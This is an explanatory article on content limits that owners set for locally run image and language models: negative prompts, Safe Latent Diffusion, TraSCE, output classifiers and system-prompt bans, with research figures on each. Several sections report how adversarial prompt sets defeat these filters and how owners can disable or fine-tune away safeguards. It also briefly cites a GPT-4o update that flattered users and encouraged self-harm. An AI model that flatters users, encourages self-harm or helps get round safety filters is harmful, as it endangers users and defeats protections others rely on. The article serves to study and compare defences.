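# User-set content limits for locally run generative models

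## What a content limit on a local model is, and whom it can bind

A generative model is a program that produces text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. Most people use such models through a company's website or app, and the company decides what its model may produce. A local model runs on hardware that the user controls, with no provider between the request and the result. The user may still want to limit what the model produces, for example by excluding gore or anything unsuitable for a classroom. A user-set limit is one that the person or community running the model chooses. A developer safeguard comes from the model's maker, who may filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or package a filter with it.

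Local models depend on open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls a model open-weight when anyone can freely download them. A checkpoint is a saved file of weights, either the maker's original or a version that someone has since retrained, merged with another model or edited. These files fit on ordinary disks. In August 2026 the programmer Willison described running a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba offline on a high-end laptop, from a single 17-gigabyte file (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*).

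The release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 shows the parts of a content limit on a local model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* offered the image model's weights for download, under a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use. The package included, by default, a safety classifier to remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user", and users could readily adjust its parameters. OpenAI's DALL-E was available only as a service, but with Stable Diffusion "they released the whole thing", as Willison (2022) put it in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. According to natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation, the classifier compared each finished image with a stored list of concepts. *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, a manual page for InvokeAI, a program that runs the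 model, describes a setting that turns the classifier on or off.

The checker was a developer safeguard because Stability AI chose to bundle it. If an owner kept it on because they did not want to see nude figures, it was also the owner's own limit. Its role depended on who could switch it off and whether that person wanted to.

### One request and the three places where a limit can act

Suppose somebody types "a knight resting in a forest" into an image program on a home computer. The program may combine this with standing text the owner has set, such as a negative prompt, which names what the image should not contain. A text encoder turns the words into numbers. The image model then starts from random noise and removes a little at each of many steps, guided by those numbers, until a picture remains. A filter may check the picture before the program displays it. The process is similar with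 a language model. The software places the owner's standing instructions before the user's message, the model generates its answer in small fragments, and the software displays them.

A limit can act on the model's input, its weights, or its finished output. Input limits include negative prompts, written rules and any filter that changes or rejects a request. In practice, one tool can limit both input and output. Open WebUI's *Filter Function*, a guide to software for running language models, describes a small add-on that can edit the message on its way to the model, the fragments of the answer as they arrive, and the complete answer afterwards.

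A limit in the weights needs no add-on. If the developer left certain pictures out of the training data, or someone later altered the checkpoint, the model may produce that content badly or rarely. A limit on the output comes last, so users may see content before it is blocked. InvokeAI warned users in 2023 that the checker examined only the final image, so anyone who had turned on previews would briefly see a coarse version of the picture before the blur covered it.

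The operator of a hosted service controls all three places. For the image generator OpenAI released in September 2026, its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes classifiers that help keep explicit material out of the training data, a language model that checks each request against policy before generation, and a monitor that checks the inputs and then the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also suspends some accounts when it detects continuing misuse. Customers can reword their requests, but they cannot change or remove the filters, which run on computers they do not control.

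### Why the owner can remove any limit

The owner of a local machine can change everything on it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences for content limits. Filters outside the model are trivial to disable. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can remove limits inside the weights. With enough of it, anyone can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this laborious. Nobody monitors use centrally or is able to recall copies. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

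Some limits are still harder to remove than others. A user can turn off a filter in a moment, but retraining a model takes data, computing time and some skill. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) describes measures taken during training as more durable for open-weight models, since users can strip out defences that act only while the model runs.

Their own experiments also show that an owner can weaken a limit by accident. They trained an image model on a collection from which they had removed every picture that their main classifier flagged as unsafe. On a test made up mostly of prompts that sought unsafe images, 16.6% of its output was unsafe. They then fine-tuned it on attractive pictures that four separate classifiers rated safe, and the figure rose to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the model more capable and its images more realistic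 in general, including unsafe ones. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model trained on filtered data to get prettier landscapes could likewise make it produce more unsafe images.

### Accidental exposure and deliberate misuse

Bengio and colleagues describe two related goals for technical safeguards, preventing misuse and preventing malfunctions. For content limits, the corresponding distinction is between deliberate misuse, where someone tries to get the forbidden content, and accidental exposure, where it appears unasked. *ART* (2024) likewise distinguishes malicious users, who craft prompts to produce unsafe images, from benign users, who get unsafe images from harmless prompts.

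Users do sometimes get inappropriate images by accident. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues report early tests of Stable Diffusion in which the prompt "veins on an arm forming a rose" produced an inappropriate image 20% of the time. They also asked for a "body" from each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the share was above 75%. The researchers traced this bias to the model's training images.

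It is harder to say how often an ordinary user encounters such pictures. Friedrich and colleagues tested seven versions of one model, each trained on a different mixture of data, on 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. With the safe prompts, 0.5% to 1.5% of images were unsafe, and the share of unsafe training images made no measurable difference. With the adversarial prompts, 18.3% to 29.2% were unsafe. By contrast, the software described in *ART* produced unsafe images from safe prompts in 56% to 63% of its attempts on three popular open models.

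The two results are compatible. *ART*'s software searches for harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images, so its success rate shows that many exist but is weak evidence of how often a person would enter one by chance. The 1% figure is closer to daily use, but it is about the same as the error rate of the classifier that did the counting, so the true rate could be lower. Stable Diffusion's users in 2022 may well have seen a higher rate, because it was trained on a largely unfiltered scrape of the web, whereas those seven models were trained on synthetic images.

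Newer models have not made deliberate misuse harder. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026, using mostly adversarial prompts, and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. Part of that rise may be because newer models draw better.

### Two ways for a filter to be wrong

A filter's miss rate is the share of unwanted items that it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it blocks. Making a filter stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false positive rate.

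How these error rates affect users depends on how common unwanted images are. Suppose a filter has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%. If 10 of 1,000 images are unwanted, it blocks nine of them and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six blocked images are harmless. If the requests come from people trying to get forbidden content, and 250 of the 1,000 images are unwanted, the same filter blocks about 38 harmless images and lets 25 unwanted ones through. The setting that annoys the first user by blocking harmless images is too lax when people are trying to get forbidden content.

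Every prompt in OpenAI's test aimed at a forbidden image. For the main model, 77.0% of prompts ended in a harmless picture anyway, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user. The 1.09% is a share of all prompts, so it understates how often the safeguards miss a forbidden image. If each blocked request would otherwise have produced one, the miss rate is 1.09 out of about 23, or nearly 5%. On the same assumption, it is about 0.6% for sexual content and about 22% for the category that covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The test contained no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure the false positive rate.

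Both rates also depend on someone's judgement of what is unwanted. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four safety classifiers on the same model's pictures, the share they judged unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. InvokeAI called its tool an "NSFW checker" (for "not safe for work") rather than a "safety checker" because it rarely missed sexual images but frequently missed violent and gory ones. It was therefore a good filter for someone who minds nudity but a poor one for someone who minds blood.

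### Four cases

Because the owner can remove anything, whether a limit is "robust" depends on who is asking for content and who holds the machine.

The easiest case is a person who wants to avoid certain content themselves. Nobody is attacking the limit, so the main risk is accidental exposure. A robust limit here misses little on ordinary prompts and raises few enough false alarms that its owner leaves it on. Even a crude filter can be enough. The supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) rejects Stable Diffusion's checker as a research instrument because of its high false positive rate, but considers it suitable for warning users. An off switch is acceptable because people need different limits; Schramowski and colleagues observe that a professional artist and a four-year-old child have different requirements. The switch is a problem for someone who sets a limit against their own later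 temptation, because they can still turn it off when tempted.

An administrator sets limits for other people: a parent for a child, a teacher for a class, a club for its members. If only the administrator can configure the machine that runs the model, and everyone else uses it through a web page, it is a small hosted service. Open WebUI lists blocking toxic messages and restricting how many messages certain users can send among its filters' uses. The limit has to withstand attempts to prompt around it, because a class of teenagers will try. The machine's permissions also have to stop users from changing the limit. A pupil who has the administrator's password is also an owner and can turn the filter off. So is a pupil who can run a model on a laptop at home, where the school's filter doesn't apply.

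Volunteers who lend their hardware to strangers need to limit what other people generate. On the AI Horde network, volunteers' computers, called workers, collect other people's requests, run them on the volunteers' graphics cards and send back the results. *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, by the network's founder, who writes as dbzer0, explains that volunteers can set a comfort level for each worker through a blacklist and a list of terms to censor, while one prohibition, on child sexual abuse material, applies to the whole network without exception. A separate filter, which dbzer0's *NSFW filter is back!* describes, keeps workers from producing adult images if their owners don't want them. Strangers cannot change a volunteer's settings, so the limit binds them. Some will seek forbidden content on purpose, however, so the adversarial figures are the ones to plan for. The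 limit also covers only that volunteer's graphics card, and a stranger who is turned away can look for a more permissive volunteer or run a model at home.

A user who owns the machine and wants the forbidden content can turn off a negative prompt or an output filter, so neither binds this person, and the filter's miss rate means little once it is off. Robustness against this user depends on what the weights cannot readily produce, and on how much skill, data and computing time it takes to restore the ability. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. User-set limits do not prevent this, because the people making the material do not set them.

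## Negative prompts and safety guidance in image generation

A negative prompt is the simplest limit the owner of an image model can set. Many programs that run these models have a text box for it beside the main prompt. People often use it to list unwanted visual defects, such as "blurry", but they can also list content such as "blood" or "nudity".

A separate box for negative prompts is useful because image models handle the word "without" badly. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion with the prompt "a man without glasses". The images scored 0.819 on a measure of how often a detector found glasses, compared with 0.122 for "a face without glasses". Part of the problem is that many training photographs of men show glasses that the captions don't mention. The text encoder also contributes, because it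 pads every prompt to a fixed length with filler symbols that absorb the meaning of the whole prompt, including the glasses. Blanking out the word "glasses" after encoding therefore failed to remove them from the images. Blanking out both the word and the filler worked, but often changed the rest of the picture. Guo and Du (2025) note in *VSF* that "a scientist who is not wearing glasses" sometimes even produces more glasses than "a scientist".

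### How guidance pushes an image away from something

Developers train an image model by adding random noise to pictures and having the network predict the noise. At each step of making a new picture, the network predicts the noise and the program subtracts a little of it. This process, called denoising, often takes about 50 steps. The prompt influences each prediction through cross-attention layers, which link each word to regions of the picture.

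Most programs then amplify the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. During training, developers randomly leave out the text for some examples, so the same network learns to predict noise with a prompt or with an empty one. At each step of generation the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

e = e_empty + s × (e_prompt − e_empty)

Here e is the prediction the program uses, and s is the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt influences that prediction. According to Schramowski and colleagues, users typically choose a scale of up to 20.

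The negative prompt came later, as a trick. Guo and Du credit the user community with discovering that a description of the unwanted content can take the place of the empty prompt:

e = e_neg + s × (e_prompt − e_neg)

The program now starts from the prediction for the unwanted content and moves away from it, towards the prompt.

Real predictions contain thousands of numbers, but suppose a single number measures how strongly a prediction leans towards blood. The empty prompt scores 0.1, the negative prompt "blood" scores 1.0, and "A knight resting in a forest" scores 0.2, since knights have some association with battle. With a guidance scale of 7.5 and no negative prompt, the result is 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.85, so guidance magnifies even this faint association. With the negative prompt, the result is 1.0 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 1.0) = −5.0, a strong push away from blood.

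If a prompt is exactly as bloody as the word "blood" by the model's predictions, it also scores 1.0. The formula then gives 1.0 + 7.5 × (1.0 − 1.0) = 1.0, so there is no push away from blood, and the result is the same as the model's prediction for "blood" itself. The negative prompt still helps, because ordinary guidance would have given 6.85.

The push equals the guidance scale times the gap between the two predictions, so it is strongest for harmless prompts and weakest for the prompts that need it most. This also makes a plain negative prompt fairly imprecise in everyday use. Li and colleagues found that it often changes a picture's structure and style along with the unwanted object.

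### When a negative prompt takes effect

The same formula applies at every step, but its effect varies from step to step. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps per image and recorded the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly the network ties each word to each part of the picture. For ten pairs of prompts, with ten random starting points, they divided the strength of a word in the negative prompt by that of the most closely related word in the main prompt, for example "glasses" by "woman".

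For nouns, the ratio peaked around step 5 and then fell as the object faded from the picture. For adjectives, it levelled off around step 10. A negative prompt can take effect only after the main prompt has produced something for it to act on. If the negative prompt is "rusty" and the main prompt asks for a coin, the coin has to appear first. Nouns show the same delay. In one example, "glasses" in a main prompt settled on a woman's face within the first four steps, while "glasses" in a negative prompt did not do so until the eighth. The network makes its two predictions separately from the same noisy picture, and they are combined only when one is subtracted from the other.

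Once both predictions contain the same object in the same place, the subtraction cancels it. Examples from Ban and colleagues support this account. A potted plant disappeared when the negative prompt's attention reached it between steps 4 and 7. In a failed attempt, the attention didn't reach the object until step 8, when it was nearly complete, and only small details changed.

A negative prompt can also create the object it names. In one study, researchers applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps and then dropped it, and the finished portrait had glasses. The same starting noise produced no glasses when there was no negative prompt. They propose that subtracting an object's shape from a blank area leaves an outline, much as adding the shape would, and that the network's later predictions fill it in. Consecutive predictions are very similar, with a correlation of up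 to 99.5% over the first 25 steps, so the tendency persists after the negative prompt is removed. The researchers tested this explanation on only five pairs of prompts, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Ordinary users are unlikely to see the effect, because a negative prompt that stays on to the end keeps suppressing the object.

The team's larger experiment indicates how well a negative prompt works when nobody is trying to defeat it. They generated images from 1,000 captions in each of six datasets, had the vision model GPT-4V list the objects in them, and then generated the images again with one of those objects in the negative prompt. A negative prompt applied at every step removed the object 63% of the time according to GPT-4V and 80% according to human judges. (The caption on these results swaps the columns, but the ratios printed beside them fit only this reading.) As a content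 limit, the plain negative prompt therefore failed between 20% and 37% of the time. The test is harsher than most everyday uses, since the model had already drawn the object for that caption.

Ban and colleagues wanted instead to remove an object without changing the rest of the picture, so they recommend applying the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. The result resembled the original more closely in about 83% of GPT-4V's comparisons, but the removal rate fell to 54%, or 65% according to the human judges. For a content limit, removal matters more than preserving the background, so it is better to leave the negative prompt on throughout.

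### Safe Latent Diffusion and its four strengths

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion 1.4, was an early attempt at a more precise tool. It leaves the negative prompt free for its usual purposes and adds a third prediction at each step, made from a written list of unwanted concepts:

e = e_empty + s × (e_prompt − e_empty − g), where g = m × (e_unsafe − e_empty)

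The extra term g moves the picture away from the list by an amount that depends on m, which the program calculates separately for every number in the prediction. It subtracts the list's value from the prompt's value. If the result is below a threshold, m depends on the size of the difference, with a cap to prevent visual artefacts. Otherwise m is zero and the program does not correct that part of the picture. Raising the threshold extends the correction to more of the picture.

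Two more settings control timing. A warm-up period delays the correction so that the main composition can form first. A momentum term then strengthens the correction wherever it keeps pointing in the same direction, which helps remove unwanted content that formed during the warm-up. The delay that Ban and colleagues later measured suggests this design was sensible, since there is little to correct in the first few steps and a correction that early may disturb the layout.

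The default list has 20 entries, among them "blood", "nudity", "drug use" and "vandalism". It is ordinary text, so an owner can add or delete entries. Owners can also choose between four strengths:

| Setting | Warm-up steps (of about 50) | Threshold | Inappropriate images on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | – | 39% |
| Plain negative prompt | – | – | 18% |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% |
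| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Schramowski and colleagues write that the weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but leaves serious injuries. It may also leave the nudes in an oil painting, which an adult artist could be happy with. When a picture would otherwise show nudity, they say, the medium setting tends to produce something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings produce something progressively closer to a dress. For applications involving children, they suggest combining the maximum setting with Stable Diffusion's output checker.

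The last column comes from I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a test set that the same team created. They searched Lexica, a public collection of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for 26 terms related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. This produced 4,703 prompts written by real users. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, so a filter that looks for bad words in the prompt would have caught very few. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and checked them with two image classifiers. Because the search selected for unpleasant pictures, the rates are far higher than an ordinary user should expect.

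The researchers conclude that their method reduces inappropriate content more than a negative prompt does. Their figures support this only for the method's strong and maximum settings. The negative prompt, which used the same list of 20 concepts, did much better than the weak setting and about as well as the medium one.

The negative prompt may have worked better than its 18% score suggests. The researchers estimated their classifiers' false positive rate at roughly 9%, the same as the score for the maximum setting, so most of the images flagged at that setting may have been harmless. If that rate holds for every setting and the classifiers miss no inappropriate images, the true share of inappropriate images was about 33% with no limit and 10% with the negative prompt. Violent images had the smallest proportional drop, from 43% with no limit to 24% with the negative prompt and 14% at the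 maximum setting.

Image quality fell modestly. A standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real photographs (lower is better) rose from 14.4 to 18.8 at the maximum setting. When people compared pictures with and without the correction, 62% to 64% judged the corrected picture at least as good. The strong setting also reduced the bias in the "body" test, with explicit nudity falling to about 9% on average and to 12% for Japan.

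These results concern a model from 2022 and are now outdated. But a later comparison between a plain negative prompt and a more elaborate correction had a different outcome.

### Vanishing guidance and a repair

*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) calls the failure in the knight example "guidance collapse". The proof only subtracts e_neg from both sides of the formula, which shows that the distance between the final prediction and the unwanted one equals the guidance scale s times the gap between the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt. At a guidance scale of 7.5, a gap of 0.8 gives a distance of 6.0, a gap of 0.1 gives 0.75, and a gap of zero gives zero.

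Only the gap between the model's predictions counts, so a prompt's prediction can be close to that of "nude" even if the prompt doesn't mention nudity. To test this in practice, the researchers compared harmless prompts with adversarial ones, which other teams had designed to get nudity past a limit. The gap fell below 1.0 with a probability of 39% for the adversarial prompts and 10% for the harmless ones.

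Their method, TraSCE, makes two changes. It keeps the difference between prompt and negative prompt but starts from the empty prompt:

e = e_empty + s × (e_prompt − e_neg)

In the example, the prompt that scored 1.0 now gives 0.1 + 7.5 × (1.0 − 1.0) = 0.1. The push is still zero, but the program now uses a neutral prediction instead of a bloody one. For the resting knight, the new formula gives −5.9 instead of −5.0, so nothing is lost there. Other researchers had already used this formula to combine several prompts in one picture, and Jain and colleagues saw that it could serve as a defence.

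TraSCE's other change is to adjust the half-finished picture when the two predictions are already close, bringing them closer still. The prompt's remaining influence then shrinks towards zero, and the neutral prediction takes over. The adjustment weakens rapidly as the gap between the predictions widens, which keeps its effect on harmless prompts small.

All the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with prompts from adversarial collections and the I2P set. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which automatic detectors found the forbidden content.

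| Test | No limit | Plain negative prompt | Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | TraSCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell (three sets) | 85–94 | 18–35 | 23–42 | 1–2 |
| Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | 95.7 | 44.4 | 52.1 | 16.6 |
| Nudity, P4D | 98.7 | 24.0 | 35.8 | 4.0 |
| Nudity, UnLearnDiffAtk | 69.7 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 0.7 |
| Nudity, I2P | 17.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Violence, Ring-A-Bell | 99.6 | 94.8 | 40.4 | 50.0 |

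Most of the gain on the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts came from the new starting point, which alone cut their success rate from 18–35% to 4–12%. Adding the adjustment step brought it down to 1–2%. The new starting point also adds little time, which helps anyone with a modest graphics card. An image took 5.5 seconds with a plain negative prompt, 6.8 with the new starting point and 14.3 with both changes.

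In these tests, the plain negative prompt beat the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion on every set of nudity prompts, the reverse of what Schramowski and colleagues found. This may be partly because the negative prompt here listed only terms for nudity, while theirs ranged from hate to theft, and a short, specific list may work better. The I2P figures here are also lower than theirs because they count only nudity.

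The negative prompt "violence, blood" hardly reduced violent content, and half of the attempts to generate it succeeded even against TraSCE. Jain and colleagues treat these numbers as indicative only, because violence is a loose concept and detectors judge it unreliably. Still, an owner who minds gore more than nudity shouldn't assume that the nudity results carry over.

TraSCE can also suppress too much. In a test with ten kinds of object, it almost completely kept the forbidden kind from appearing, but a classifier's accuracy on the other nine fell from 78% to 56%. Accuracy on those nine fell less with methods that edit the model's weights, which were helped by an explicit list of things to preserve.

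The adversarial results matter mainly to administrators and volunteers who run a model for other people. The tests cover a user who can type any prompt but has no access to the machine, and a plain negative prompt is too weak against such a user. People who limit only their own output gain much less from the repair. On I2P, whose prompts come from ordinary users, the plain negative prompt had already reduced nudity from 17.8% to 0.7%.

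### Letting another model watch the picture

A fixed negative prompt only covers what its writer thought of, and it affects every picture, even when there is nothing to remove. *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (Chang, Kim and Choi, 2025) addresses both problems with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. At ten of the 50 generation steps, the program estimates the finished picture and passes this estimate to the vision-language model. The model's description of any inappropriate elements becomes the negative prompt for the following steps. The early estimates are blurry, but the team found that the model could often still recognise objects in them. Once an element disappears, the next negative prompt can leave it out.

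A dynamic negative prompt improves on a fixed one mostly in images that need no correction. On 100 harmless prompts, a fixed negative prompt at a strength of 15 lowered the score for how well the images matched their prompts from 0.312 to 0.296, while the dynamic version scored 0.311. The dynamic version also changed the images far less, scoring about 13 on a measure of overall difference, compared with 136 for the fixed prompt, although 100 prompts are too few for this measure to be precise.

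The fixed prompt usually blocked more than the dynamic version at the same strength. On the P4D set, 5.3% of adversarial prompts succeeded against the fixed prompt and 22.5% against the dynamic version. Even at a strength of 25, the dynamic version let through 8.6% on P4D, more than the fixed prompt did at 15. Chang and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their claim that for every fixed setting some dynamic setting is better on both safety and fidelity to the prompt. The dynamic method seems to give up some blocking for much better ordinary images. It is also slower, taking about 30 seconds per image, compared with 12 for a fixed negative prompt and 8 for none.

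That may be a good trade-off for a self-imposed limit, since false alarms and spoiled pictures tempt people to switch a limit off. The instructions to the vision-language model can include examples, so an owner could in principle use them to describe personal dislikes, but the experiments covered only conventional unsafe content.

*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) also uses a separate model to judge the image, but without a negative prompt. The user describes unwanted classes in words. At each step, the program estimates the finished picture and compares it with each description using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. It nudges the picture away from the closest match only if that match exceeds a threshold. This is useful when the image model represents a concept poorly, because the check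 relies on CLIP instead. In principle, the same design works with any classifier that can show which changes to the picture would lower its score.

### Models that run without standard guidance

All the formulas above need at least two predictions per step, but many recent models make only one. Developers produce these fast models by distillation, training a model to reach in eight steps or fewer a result that normally takes dozens. Such models usually run with classifier-free guidance switched off, so the negative prompt has no effect because it is never subtracted.

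Z-Image-Turbo is a fast model from Tongyi-MAI, a group at the Chinese company Alibaba. Tongyi-MAI's *PROMPTING GUIDE*, a discussion thread on the model's download page, includes a reply telling a user that the model "does not use negative prompts at all". The group also publishes an undistilled version, whose documentation, *Z-Image*, lists full support for guidance and negative prompts. That version is slower, taking 28 to 50 steps per image instead of eight. An owner who switches from the slower version to the faster one therefore loses any limit set through negative prompts, and might not notice if the program still displays the negative prompt box.

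FLUX.2, from the German company Black Forest Labs, doesn't support negative prompts either. The company's help page *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?*, updated in June 2026, tells users to describe what they want instead, for example "empty street, deserted scene" in place of "no people". That advice is reasonable for composing one picture, but it doesn't replace a standing limit, because no single phrase describes the absence of gore in every picture someone might request. The company's newer release, announced in October in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), comes as a base model for fine-tuning and a distilled model for fast generation.

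Applying standard guidance to a distilled model doesn't help. Guo and Du tried it on a fast four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, asking for a Canadian winter landscape with "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake stayed and the colours became badly oversaturated. In *Normalized Attention Guidance*, Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) explain that over dozens of small steps, the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt remain similar enough for their difference to be meaningful. When each step replaces many, the predictions diverge into two different pictures, and subtracting one from the other produces artefacts.

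Chen and colleagues move the subtraction inside the network. The program computes the cross-attention results for both prompts, pushes the positive prompt's result away from the negative one, limits how far it can move, and blends it with the original. The method requires no retraining. Their examples show it removing glasses or a tiger from the output of FLUX.1-schnell, a four-step model. It also works on FLUX.1-dev, which takes 25 steps but lacks standard guidance. Their measurements are of little use for judging content limits, because Chen and colleagues used "Low resolution, blurry" as the negative prompt throughout and scored image quality.

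Guo and Du measured the removal of unwanted content. Their method, Value Sign Flip, feeds the main and negative prompts into the same attention calculation but reverses the sign of the negative prompt's contribution. The reversed contribution cancels the unwanted content where the emerging picture resembles it and has only a weak effect elsewhere. They compare this to noise-cancelling headphones.

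One test used 200 deliberately difficult pairs of prompts and negative prompts written by OpenAI's o3 model, such as a bicycle with "wheels" as the negative prompt. A vision-language model judged whether the unwanted part was missing from each image. With no negative guidance, the part was missing in 19.5% of images. Value Sign Flip raised this to 42% at a setting that favours quality and 54.5% at a stronger one, taking about three seconds per image. Normalized Attention Guidance reached 22% at its usual settings and 32% after tuning for removal. Standard guidance on an undistilled model with 28 steps reached only 30%. With Qwen-Image, a large open-weight model, an ordinary negative prompt scored 19%, and stating the exclusion in the main prompt scored 10%.

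These scores understate what a negative prompt can do for a typical content limit, since leaving blood out of a forest scene is much easier than drawing a bicycle without wheels. They also come from the inventors' own test set. They are more useful for comparing methods, and human judges in a small check also favoured Value Sign Flip. Owners can already use it through an add-on for ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models locally. After finishing their work, Guo and Du learned that a community project called NegPiP used a similar idea, developed independently.

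## Written instructions and models trained to follow a user's safety settings

Negative prompts are a tool for image models. For a local language model, the simplest limit is a sentence in the system prompt, the text that the software places before every conversation. This requires no training or extra software, and the owner can change it in seconds.

Suppose a family runs a language model on a shared computer for homework and bedtime stories. The parents are fine with battles and sword fights but not graphic violence. They might begin with the instruction "Do not mention blood, gore or severed limbs."

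### Why "do not mention X" can fail

This rule puts the unwanted words in front of the model, and a word that has just appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in nine open models, from the small GPT-2 to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They built 5,000 prompts from templates such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." They added up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler after the ban, then measured how probable the forbidden word was as the next token.

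The banned word was far more probable soon after the ban than at the end of the longest filler. The rebound was strongest with filler on the same topic and weakest with repetitive filler. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, it peaked at about 13 bits. Each bit is a doubling, so this is an increase of several thousand times. Only gpt-oss-20b showed almost no rebound, and sometimes it showed the reverse.

These figures sound worse than they are, because a very unlikely word can become thousands of times likelier and still hardly ever appear. The team measured probabilities without having the models write anything. The comparison is also weak, because any recently mentioned word may be more probable than one mentioned a thousand tokens ago, whether or not the text forbids it. Mann and colleagues prepared matching prompts without the ban, which could separate the effect of the ban from that of recency, but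 they did not use them in their main measure. They also write that longer filler intensifies the rebound, but in 26 of their 27 combinations of model and filler, the rebound had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of filler lengths.

Actual failure rates come from Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, who tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 questions with one natural one-word answer. The model had to complete "The capital of France is ___", for example, without using the word "Paris". Rana first measured how probable the forbidden word was with no ban in place, a quantity he calls semantic pressure, or P₀, and then sampled 16 answers to each question with the ban. When P₀ was below 0.2, the forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers. When it was 0.8 or more, the word appeared in 44%. A logistic curve fits the trend:

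probability of failure = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, so the curve runs from about 5% at P₀ = 0 to 45% at P₀ = 1. Individual questions vary widely around it. (These are corrected figures. Rana found errors in the first version of the study and reran every experiment.)

The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the questions where the model failed and in 13% of those where it succeeded. More often, failures occurred because the ban's effect was too weak. Among high-pressure questions, it lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Rana traced the difference to the last six of the model's 28 layers, the successive stages of its computation. In these layers, the feed-forward networks, which process each token position separately, pushed towards the forbidden word, while attention, which carries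 information between positions, pushed against it. In failures, the feed-forward networks pushed harder and attention pushed less.

Rana tested whether these layers mattered by replacing their activations (the numbers a layer passes on) with those from a run without the ban. The forbidden word's probability rose by as much as 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed the ban but fell by up to 0.15 in cases where it had not, so in those failures the ban's effect on these layers had made the word more likely.

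Mann and colleagues explain the rebound differently, by switching off the attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time. They found that 15 to 20 of more than 1,000 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of it. In Rana's study, however, the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so that pattern can't explain why some bans fail. The two studies used different models and measured different things, and the mechanism remains unsettled.

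For the family, Rana's test is close to a worst case, because he chose questions whose obvious answer was the forbidden word. Few sentences in a bedtime story can only end in "blood", but a child who asks what happens when a sword hits an arm makes the model much more likely to use the word. Rana suggests forbidding a category instead of specific words, or stating what is wanted, though he didn't test either. The parents could write, "Keep every scene suitable for a seven-year-old. Characters may fight, but never describe injuries."

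### How well a plain instruction can work

Results from the party game Taboo are more encouraging. A player describes a word without using five forbidden words, which are usually the most natural ones. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models play it in Italian with 194 cards. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, 34.0% of the descriptions from Google's Gemma 3 4B obeyed the rules. Listing them raised this to 91.2%. With the same instruction, gpt-oss-20b complied 72.2% of the time when it answered directly and 97.4% when it first wrote out its reasoning. An owner who relies on written rules therefore has good reason to leave reasoning on, although it makes answers slower.

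*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) presents a benchmark of 103 rules of the kind that users or organisations write for themselves, with 1,500 prompts in five settings. Across 33 models, compliance improved with methods that had the model deliberate over its answer or revise it.

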